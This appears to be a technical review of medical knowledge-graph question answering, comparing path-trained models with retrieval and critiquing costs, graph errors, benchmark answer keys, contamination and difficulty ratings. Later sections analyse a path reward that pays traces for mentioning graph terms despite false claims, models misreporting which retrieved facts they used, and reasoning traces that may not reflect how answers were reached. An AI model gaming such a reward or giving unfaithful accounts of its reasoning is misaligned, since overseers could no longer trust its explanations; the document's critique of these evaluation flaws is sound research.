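Training costs a lot once, while retrieval adds a little to every question. If training costs $F$, retrieval adds $\Delta$ tokens to a question and each token costs $p$, the two cost the same after

$$N=\frac{F}{\Delta\,p}$$

questions. One QwQ-Med run used eight H100 chips for about 20 hours, or 160 GPU-hours. Assume, purely for illustration, that an H100 costs $3 an hour and that Gemini charges $10 per million tokens of output. The run then costs $480 and its 26 million tokens of traces cost $260, for a total of $740. This leaves out question writing, grading, failed runs and salaries. Both systems need the graph, so its cost cancels out.

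Assume also that extra tokens cost $0.30 per million. The first row below is for 50 triples written as plain sentences, which averaged 644 tokens in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*. The other rows use measurements from *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*. They show how many more tokens each system used on WebQSP questions than the same kind of model, Qwen3-235B, used to answer step by step unaided.

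| Retrieval | Extra tokens per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 triples in the prompt | 644 | 3.8 million questions |
| *Reasoning on Graphs* | 686 | 3.6 million |
| ReKnoS | 2,521 | 980,000 |
| Think-on-Graph | 6,557 | 380,000 |

If the hospital retrains from scratch every month, it has to reach the break-even number of questions each month. A company that serves millions of users might reach it, but a single hospital probably wouldn't. The break-even number also depends on the format of the triples. The same 50 triples take 2,383 tokens in N-Triples, a format for exchanging graph data, which would lower it to about 1 million questions.

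GPU time allows a rough check without prices. KG-R1, the 3-billion-parameter search agent, answered 3.7 questions per second on one H100 when it handled 64 at a time. At that rate, it could answer about 2.1 million questions in 160 GPU-hours, including searches. A model as large as QwQ would be perhaps ten times slower, so it could answer about 200,000 in the same time.

The calculation assumes that the trained model saves tokens, but it may not. Its training traces average about 1,100 tokens, and generated tokens usually cost several times more than prompt tokens. With voting, QwQ-Med-3 writes as many as 16 answers to one question, or about 17,600 tokens if each is that long. If retrieval lets a model give one short answer instead, the cost of training is never recovered. But a difficult patient case may need long reasoning even with the right facts in the prompt. The cost therefore depends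 more on how much the model writes than on the retrieved triples.

Searching a stored graph takes little computing by comparison. *LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a UMLS graph of 407,000 nodes and 3.4 million links that fits in 1.5 gigabytes of memory. In the paper's tests, NetworkX, an ordinary Python library, averaged 0.2 milliseconds for a one-hop search and 94 milliseconds for three hops. KG-R1 took an average of 6.4 seconds to answer a single question, so the language model presumably accounts for most of that time.

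### Checking the explanation

A retrieval program can keep a record of every link it follows. Cheng and colleagues do this with matrices. A row of zeros and ones, $q^{(0)}$, marks the starting entities. One matrix, SUB, records which entity each triple starts from, and another, OBJ, records where it ends. A one-hop search is then

$$q^{(1)}=q^{(0)}\cdot\text{SUB}\cdot\text{OBJ}$$

If $q^{(0)}$ marks diabetes, multiplying by SUB selects every triple that starts with diabetes, including the one that leads to kidney disease. Multiplying by OBJ then marks the entities at the other end of those triples. Repeating both steps from kidney disease reaches anaemia. The program saves the triples selected at each hop, so it can print the whole path with its relations, and a doctor can look up where each triple came from.

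A path that readers can check may still be a poor reason for an answer. In their published example, Klila and colleagues asked Llama whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis. Llama answered no without retrieval and yes, the expected answer, with it. The retrieved path runs from ibudilast to "CTRP Terminology" and on to multiple sclerosis. It shows only that both terms belong to the same vocabulary list, which isn't evidence that the drug works. Klila and colleagues present this as a success for explainability, and in a way it is, because anyone who reads the path can see that the answer lacks support.

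A path-trained model produces statements from its weights. These may be wrong, and the model keeps no record of where they came from. A program can check them against the graph afterwards, but the system then needs a copy of the graph and a way to search it, as retrieval does.

Models that retrieve can also misreport what is in their prompts. When *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* asked models to list the triples they had used, 91.4% of the listed triples matched ones in the prompt. The figure fell to 88.8% when unrelated triples filled about half of the prompt, although the answers were just as accurate. A program can catch those mismatches but can't determine whether the model relied on the triples that do match, which is a problem for both trained and retrieving models.

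### Training and retrieval together

Training could teach a model how to combine facts while retrieval supplies the current ones. The evidence is encouraging but thin. *MedJudgeRAG* (2026) describes a model that answers medical multiple-choice questions from retrieved material. The model was trained on examples that contain part of a graph and reasoning that refers to it. A control model was trained on the same retrieved material and reasoning, but without the graph or any mention of it. The model trained with the graph did better in 18 of 20 settings, even though neither model had to write out a graph when answering.

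Results were best when the loss gave little or no weight to reproducing the graph. The graph version did worse in two settings, both of which gave this much more weight. That fits the idea that a graph is more useful for shaping the reasoning than as text to memorise. The control model also beat ordinary retrieval, so training on how to reason through the options helped even without a graph.

Developers can also train the model that retrieves passages. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned this model and the model that writes the answer, both separately and together. All the strategies improved answers by about the same amount but required very different amounts of computation. The researchers conclude that the best choice depends partly on whether the training data labels which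 passages are relevant. Questions made from graph paths include these labels.

*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) trained three graph retrievers on questions whose correct triples were known. These retrievers scored 4% to 14% higher than the same retrievers trained on the shortest paths to the answers. The difference in what the two versions retrieved was negligible for one-hop questions and grew sharply with more hops. Researchers could therefore use the 24,000 Princeton questions to train a retriever as well as a reasoner, but nobody seems to have tried this.

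A combined system also has to handle conflicts between trained-in and retrieved facts. For example, a path-trained model may have learned in 2008 that omeprazole suits patients on clopidogrel, while the search now returns the warning against it. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested models that were free to use their own knowledge but had the wrong facts in the prompt. They scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the others. Remembered answers can evidently survive misleading retrieval, which helps when they are right. But the wrong facts in that test were about something else and didn't contradict what the models remembered. Whether path training makes a model less likely to accept a correction is still untested, and this may matter more than a few points of accuracy for a system that gives advice about drugs.

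## Errors in the graph and weaknesses in the tests

A path-trained model and a retrieval system both inherit the mistakes in their graph, but they differ in how far a mistake spreads and whether anyone can remove it afterwards. The benchmarks also contain mistakes, some of which favour the systems being tested.

### What one false triple does

Under clinical guidelines, doctors should not give metformin, a common diabetes drug, to patients with severe kidney disease. A program that extracts triples from a sentence stating this rule could easily produce the false triple (metformin, causes, kidney disease).

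In a retrieval system, a wrong triple about metformin and the kidneys reaches the prompt when someone asks about them, and the model will probably repeat the error. A doctor who finds the answer odd can read the retrieved triples, spot the wrong one and have an editor delete it, but the error stays in the graph if nobody checks.

In the Princeton pipeline, one language model would write a question whose answer key gives metformin as the cause of a patient's failing kidneys, and another would write a trace to justify it. The graders might reject the item, since they are prompted to check medical accuracy as well as agreement with the source. If they accept it, fine-tuning would make the model more likely to give the false explanation, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen that tendency. Under Kansal and Jha's reward, an attempt that picks the medically sound option gets −1 for the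 answer, while one that picks metformin gets 0.1, plus up to 1.5 more for using the path's words. Deleting the triple from the graph after training would not change the model.

A false triple also spoils every path that uses it. If a share $e$ of the triples is false, and the false ones are spread evenly, the chance that a path of $k$ hops contains at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^k$$

With 1% of triples false, this is 3.0% for three hops and 4.9% for five. With 5% false, it is 14% and 23%.

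The true share of wrong triples is unknown for most of these graphs, but Fonseka and Jha's repair loop gives a rough minimum. Their reviewing models rejected 45 of the 6,018 gastroparesis triples after one model's errors and 49 after another's. For diabetes, they rejected 41 and 61 of the 5,954 triples. If the reviewers were right, at least about 0.7–1.0% of the triples were wrong.

The reviewers saw only the model's wrong answers, so they missed any false triples that it had learned and answered as expected. The final score of 100% therefore doesn't show how many false triples the model learned. The earlier graders didn't keep false triples out either, since all 6,018 gastroparesis triples ended up with a question that passed, including the ones that the reviewers later rejected. Doctors could estimate the error rate much better by checking a random sample. With 400 triples and a true error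 rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points.

### What gets lost between text and triple

Fonseka and Jha built their gastroparesis graph with GraphMERT, an extraction system from the same Princeton group. In one of their published examples, the source passage includes a warning that symptoms of gastroparesis don't necessarily match how slowly the stomach empties, and that severe symptoms can occur without a matching test result. The extracted triple (vomiting, associated finding of, delayed gastric emptying) leaves out this warning. Another triple from the passage, (early satiety, associated finding of, gastric emptying), leaves out the word "delayed", so it links feeling full too soon with the stomach's normal function.

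Neither triple is dangerous, and a reader who had the passage would understand both. But a path-trained model gets only the question and trace that a second model wrote from the triple. If the second model's training didn't cover the missing warning, the trace won't include it.

The extraction also yields few facts for the amount of text. About 26,000 open-access articles produced 6,900 gastroparesis triples, 6,018 of them distinct, or roughly one for every four articles. GraphMERT has a threshold for how closely a triple must match the text it came from. Raising it gives fewer but more specific triples, and lowering it lets in more triples that are only loosely related to the text.

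### Missing triples

If the graph lacks the triple (kidney disease, causes, anaemia), a search that starts from diabetes stops at kidney disease. The system may then find another route, let the model answer from memory, or decline to answer.

Missing links harm training less directly. The pipeline can't write questions about them, but the model keeps whatever it had already learned about anaemia. The harm comes through the path reward, which favours explanations that follow links in the graph. If the graph connects diabetes with anaemia only through metformin and low vitamin B12, and two attempts reach the same answer, one through B12 and the other through the kidneys, training pushes the model away from the kidney explanation even though it is equally sound.

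Researchers usually study gaps in a graph by deleting triples. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses versions of WebQSP and CWQ in which a program removes triples needed for the answer with a probability of 20% or 40%. At 40%, if the deletions are independent, a two-hop path stays intact 36% of the time and a four-hop path only 13% of the time. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) reports that its system's accuracy fell steadily as the researchers deleted more of the paths that support the answers. Its searches also got faster, but only because there was less graph to search.

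Such drops are hard to interpret because, as *MissDiag* (2026) points out, a lower score combines the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it, and the rules of the test. For example, two systems might lose the same triple. One guesses the right answer from memory, and the other correctly reports that the graph has no answer. If the test gives no credit for declining to answer, the second system looks more fragile, although a hospital might prefer it.

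*What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing benchmarks because many of their questions can be answered directly from facts in the graph. A system can do well on those questions by looking up the answer, which is little evidence that it could work out an answer when the graph lacks that fact.

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, object to random deletion because real gaps are irregular and unpredictable. They built a test from facts that changed or appeared after the graph was fixed. This test is probably harder than one made by random deletion. A drug approved last month may have no triples in the graph, but when a program deletes one triple about a well-known drug, dozens of others remain, and a model can often infer the missing one from them.

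Some systems try to fill the gaps as they search. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) describes one that recovers missing paths using evidence from the rest of the graph. Its advantage over other systems without task-specific training grew as the graph became sparser. Most of its remaining errors came from failing to retrieve the needed facts, not from the language model's poor choices among the retrieved facts.

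Filling gaps can weaken one of the main arguments for retrieval, though, because a filled-in triple may be true without any source a reader could check, as the title of *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* suggests. In that paper's experiments, every system gets the full Wikipedia text for 6,040 entities, including those on the paths to the answers. An ordinary user wouldn't know in advance which pages to collect.

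### Few good graphs outside medicine

Kansal and Jha say that any technical field that can be represented as a graph is a candidate for their method, "from organic chemistry to case law". Behl has since tried the method in chemistry, in a thesis that could draw on an existing database of chemicals. Law is a less convincing example, because Dedhia and colleagues name law and banking as fields without a standard graph and leave open whether the method would work there.

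A legal graph could easily record that one judgment overruled another. But whether a rule applies to a client depends on the country, the date and the facts of the case, and a plain triple cannot record those conditions. Medical graphs have the same problem, as the gastroparesis warning shows, but doctors and librarians have spent decades agreeing on medical terms and relations.

Automatic extraction reduces the work of building a graph but doesn't eliminate it. GraphMERT needs an initial "seed" graph as well as text, so researchers in a field without one must first produce some triples another way. The extracted triples also need checking. At one minute per triple, an expert would need about 100 hours to check the 6,018 gastroparesis triples and 743 hours for the 44,561 links in the first Princeton graph. PrimeKG's four million relationships would take one person more than 30 working years.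 Nobody would check all of them by hand, so a large graph needs checks on a sample of its triples and a way for users to report errors.

Dedhia and colleagues also mention that a graph has a closed vocabulary. If a disease has no node, the model can't get a training question about it, however many paths the program draws.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Much of the evidence on retrieval comes from WebQSP and CWQ, and both have serious faults. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 16 question sets by hand. They judged 52% of 100 WebQSP answers and 49.3% of 300 CWQ answers correct. The margins of error at these sample sizes are about 10 points for WebQSP and 6 for CWQ. The average over all 16 sets was 57%. GrailQA had a lower share of correct answers, at 30%, but its sample was only 60 questions.

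The errors are of several kinds:

- Some answers don't fit the question. "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the answer 2005.
- Others are out of date. The answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- Some questions list one answer when many are right, and others could refer to several people. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" might be about a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic-strip neighbour or any of several athletes.
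- A few have no factual answer, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"

Exact matching also marks some correct answers wrong. For a question asking what the Australian dollar is called, the listed answer is "AUD", so a system that answers "Australian dollar" gets no credit.

Many systems score well above 52% on WebQSP, the share of sampled questions whose answer keys the auditors accepted. Luo and colleagues' graph-constrained system found a listed answer for 92.7% of the questions. If the audit sample is typical, roughly 40% of all the questions must have counted as successes with an answer key that the auditors rejected. Some of these answers can still be right, as when a system names one person from an incomplete list. A system that reads a fixed copy of Freebase will also find the same outdated president as the answer key, and one trained on WebQSP questions can learn how its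 annotators tended to answer.

The faults therefore don't affect every system equally. Scoring favors systems that follow old Freebase triples over models that rely on newer knowledge, which makes WebQSP and CWQ poor tests for comparing trained-in facts with retrieved ones. Comparisons between two versions of the same retriever are safer, because both use the same graph and the same bad questions, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one version is better.

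Correct reference answers aren't enough to make a good test either. Zhang and colleagues judged 98.7% of the sampled answers in FreebaseQA correct, but GPT-4o answered 90.4% of its questions without any graph, so the dataset is of little use for testing whether a graph helps.

Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions from Wikidata. A program starts from an important topic and collects some of its neighbours. A language model expands this small graph until it contains enough for a question with several hops, then writes the question, the answer and a formal database query. The program runs the query and accepts the question if the results match the proposed answer. In a manual check of 300 questions, 96% were accurate. GPT-4.1 and recent graph retrieval systems scored only moderately on the dataset.

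The query returns every matching answer in Wikidata, which should largely prevent incomplete answer lists. It can't detect a false triple, because it would return the same false answer. The team also checked its own questions, so an outside audit would be useful.

Dedhia and colleagues relied on two language models to check ICD-Bench, their medical test. The sample question that opens Kansal and Jha's paper suggests that doctors should check it too. A man with a tumour of the small intestine has low antibody levels, and the expected explanation is protein loss from chronic diarrhoea and "complement hyperactivation". Complement is a group of immune proteins in the blood, and strong activation usually uses them up. But the man's levels of two of these proteins, C3 and C4, are normal. The answer may still be the best of the four, but half of its explanation has no support in the case. Perhaps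 the path used to write the question included a rare genetic disease whose full name contains "complement hyperactivation".

### How much of ICD-Bench appeared in training

The ICD-Bench questions come from the same graph as the training questions, and most share at least one triple with them. This overlap is hard to avoid because Kansal and Jha's 24,660 training questions have about two triples each, or roughly 49,000 in total, and the whole graph has 44,561 links. Their main text describes a strict separation of training and test "at the path and entity levels", but their appendix says that they deliberately allowed shared entities and single triples. The appendix must be more accurate, because paths that share a triple also share its entities.

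Accuracy was 78.4% on test questions that share a three-triple chain with training and 82.0% on those that share none, which is weak evidence against memorisation. Only 1.0% of the test questions, about 37, share such a chain. A score of 78.4% would be 29 right out of 37, and one more correct answer would have nearly closed the gap. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the comparison can't show much for or against memorisation.

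The groups also differ in path length. A two-hop question can't share three triples with anything, so those 37 questions all have longer paths, on which this model did better than average. A fairer analysis would compare questions with equally long paths and subtract the original Qwen3's accuracy in each group to show how much training added.

Dedhia and colleagues' rule for removing overlapping questions covers only identical paths, so as they describe it, it doesn't exclude a three-hop training path that contains a two-hop test path. For example, a model could train on obesity → diabetes → kidney disease → anaemia and then be tested on diabetes → kidney disease → anaemia. ICD-Bench has 1,500 two-hop questions, and it would be easy to count how many of their paths lie entirely within a longer training path.

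### Difficulty defined by one model's failures

ICD-Bench rates its questions from 1 to 5 for difficulty, based on how often the original QwQ answered each one correctly in 16 attempts. QwQ got many questions right every time or wrong every time. The researchers, Dedhia and colleagues, set the boundaries between levels so that QwQ's accuracy fell roughly evenly from one level to the next. Path length had no meaningful relation to QwQ's success.

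QwQ's near-zero score on the hardest level therefore results from how Dedhia and colleagues chose the questions, and can't also be a finding about QwQ. They nevertheless take QwQ-Med-3's large gain at that level as evidence that training on deeper paths is necessary for hard questions. Almost any change to the model would have produced its biggest gain there, because QwQ started near zero on the hardest level and had almost no room to improve on the easiest.

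A score of zero out of 16 is also strange on a test with four options. Someone guessing at random would miss all 16 times with a probability of only

$$0.75^{16}\approx 0.01$$

So on most of these questions, QwQ consistently preferred an option that the answer key marks as wrong. Either QwQ has a firm misconception or the key is wrong, and faulty questions would tend to collect at level 5. A model trained on thousands of questions from the same pipeline could learn to agree with the key in either case. A panel of doctors could answer a sample of the level 5 questions without seeing the key, which would show how many are faulty rather than hard.

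The ratings also distort the comparison between Kansal and Jha's 14B model and QwQ-Med-3, which is more than twice as large. Both models could vote over 16 answers per question.

| Difficulty | Kansal and Jha, 14B | QwQ-Med-3, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 94.23% | 96.75% |
| Level 2 | 85.63% | 83.79% |
| Level 3 | 80.33% | 79.33% |
| Level 4 | 71.50% | 70.56% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 59.05% | 49.69% |

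Kansal and Jha read the last row as a sign that path rewards help a smaller model "out-reason" a larger one. But QwQ-Med-3 was trained from QwQ, and the levels depend on QwQ's own results. Level 1 consists of questions QwQ got right and level 5 of questions it got wrong, so QwQ-Med-3 starts with an advantage at level 1 and a handicap at level 5. The 14B model was trained from Qwen3, which comes from the same company but makes somewhat different mistakes. Even if the two training methods were equally good, one would expect QwQ-Med-3 to be ahead at level 1 and well behind at level 5, which is about what the results show. Basing the ratings on a third, unrelated model would remove the problem.

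### Shuffling the options

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by picking up patterns in the options. To check for this, Kansal and Jha rearranged the three wrong options and left the correct one in place. Accuracy fell from 83.62% to 82.45% for their full method, and from 75.95% to 74.91% for fine-tuning alone. They compare these drops with the 4–6% drops that other researchers found for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those figures come from a different set of medical questions.

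The correct option never moved, so the test can't detect a preference for particular letters. A model that had learned to favour C would keep every point it gained that way. Fonseka and Jha tested for this by shuffling all four options and found average changes of about one point or less. They had also balanced the correct letters in their training data.

Kansal and Jha credit the stability to their high-quality data, but the original Qwen3 was just as stable in Fonseka and Jha's tests. On one set of gastroparesis questions, its accuracy rose by about half a point after shuffling. The model probably had little positional bias to begin with.

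Shuffling the options doesn't remove clues in their wording, because the clues move with the text. The correct option might tend to be longer or more specific than the others, or be the only one that mentions a drug. A simple check is to hide the patient story and give the model only the four options. Chance is 25%, so a trained model that scored 50% would have learned a good deal about how the question writer phrases correct answers. Running the same check on the original Qwen3 would show how much of this came from training.

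### A right answer from a false premise

Kansal and Jha's trace about the 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma reaches the correct answer, the risk of birth defects, but includes a claim that undermines it. The trace describes her as "not yet of childbearing age" and a few sentences later calls effective contraception essential. If she were not yet of childbearing age, she wouldn't need contraception, and another option might be more pressing.

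The trace also includes the claim that anabolic steroids can sometimes treat asthma, which is not a recognised use, and an unsupported link between peginesatide, an anaemia drug, and risks for people with a BRCA1 mutation. The final answer doesn't depend on either claim, so a test that marks only the answer letter can't detect them.

The path behind the question isn't much better. Read from left to right, it begins with a cancer that "may treat" brain tumours, which makes no sense. Some of the arrows must run backwards, and the intended links are probably these:

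- Etoposide, the chemotherapy drug in the question, may treat both Ewing's sarcoma and brain tumours.
- Hydroxycarbamide may also treat brain tumours.
- Doctors should avoid both hydroxycarbamide and oxandrolone in pregnancy.

On this reading, the path connects two cancers that share a drug, then two drugs that share a warning. Each link is reasonable, but together they don't explain anything about the patient.

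The reward would hardly have discouraged this trace in training. If etoposide is on the path, the path's entities contain eight different words, and the trace includes five of them: Ewing's, sarcoma, etoposide, pregnancy and oxandrolone. That gives a path reward of 1.05 and a total of 1.15, out of a possible 1.6. The false statement about her age does not lower the reward. Replacing it with an irrelevant mention of hydroxycarbamide would raise the reward by 0.15.

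Kansal and Jha's other published trace has a similar problem. A six-month-old has a large kidney mass and a mutation that raises the risk of certain cancers. The trace calls the mass a brain tumour. It correctly picks a widened chest shadow as the most urgent finding, but its reason is that the shadow suggests a thymoma, a tumour of the thymus that is extremely rare in babies. The possibility of a second cancer or a spread of the first would be a better reason to investigate. Two examples can't show how common such errors are, but the researchers chose both to illustrate good reasoning.

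### Whether the trace produced the answer

Even a trace without errors might not be how the model reached its answer. It could settle on an option early and then write a plausible explanation. A trace is faithful if its steps actually lead to the answer, and it takes an experiment to find out:

1. Stop the trace just after a step such as "diabetes has damaged his kidneys".
2. Change the step, for example to "his kidneys are healthy".
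3. Let the model continue, and see whether it still answers "anaemia".

If altering a step rarely changes the model's answer, the answer didn't depend much on that step. The model might also have corrected the alteration, so the researchers would have to read some of the continuations to check.

Neither Dedhia and colleagues nor Kansal and Jha report such an experiment. Dedhia and colleagues did find that their trained models stated more of the hops and answered more questions correctly. The hops could have led to the answers, or training could have improved both separately.

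Deciding whether a hop appears requires judgement. In one ICD-Bench path, ethinylestradiol, a hormone in contraceptive pills, is a risk factor for stroke, which may cause gliosis, a kind of scarring in the brain. QwQ-Med-3 reaches the right answer, gliosis, mainly through the patient's migraines. In its reasoning, the hormone may have worsened the migraines, which may have led to small, unnoticed areas of poor blood flow. Whether that counts as the stroke hop depends on how strict the judge is.

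Retrieval experiments offer some indirect evidence that a model's answer can be right when its stated path is wrong. When Luo and colleagues let their model write paths freely, just over half of its right answers on CWQ came with a path that isn't in the graph, so those paths can't have been sound reasons for the answers.

Kansal and Jha could test their main claim with the same editing experiment, by changing the intermediate steps in traces from two models, one trained with the path reward and one trained only on answers. If the path reward teaches a model to reason through kidney disease, changing that step should alter its answer more often than it alters the other model's. If the reward mostly teaches the model to mention kidney disease, the edit should alter its answer no more often than the other model's.
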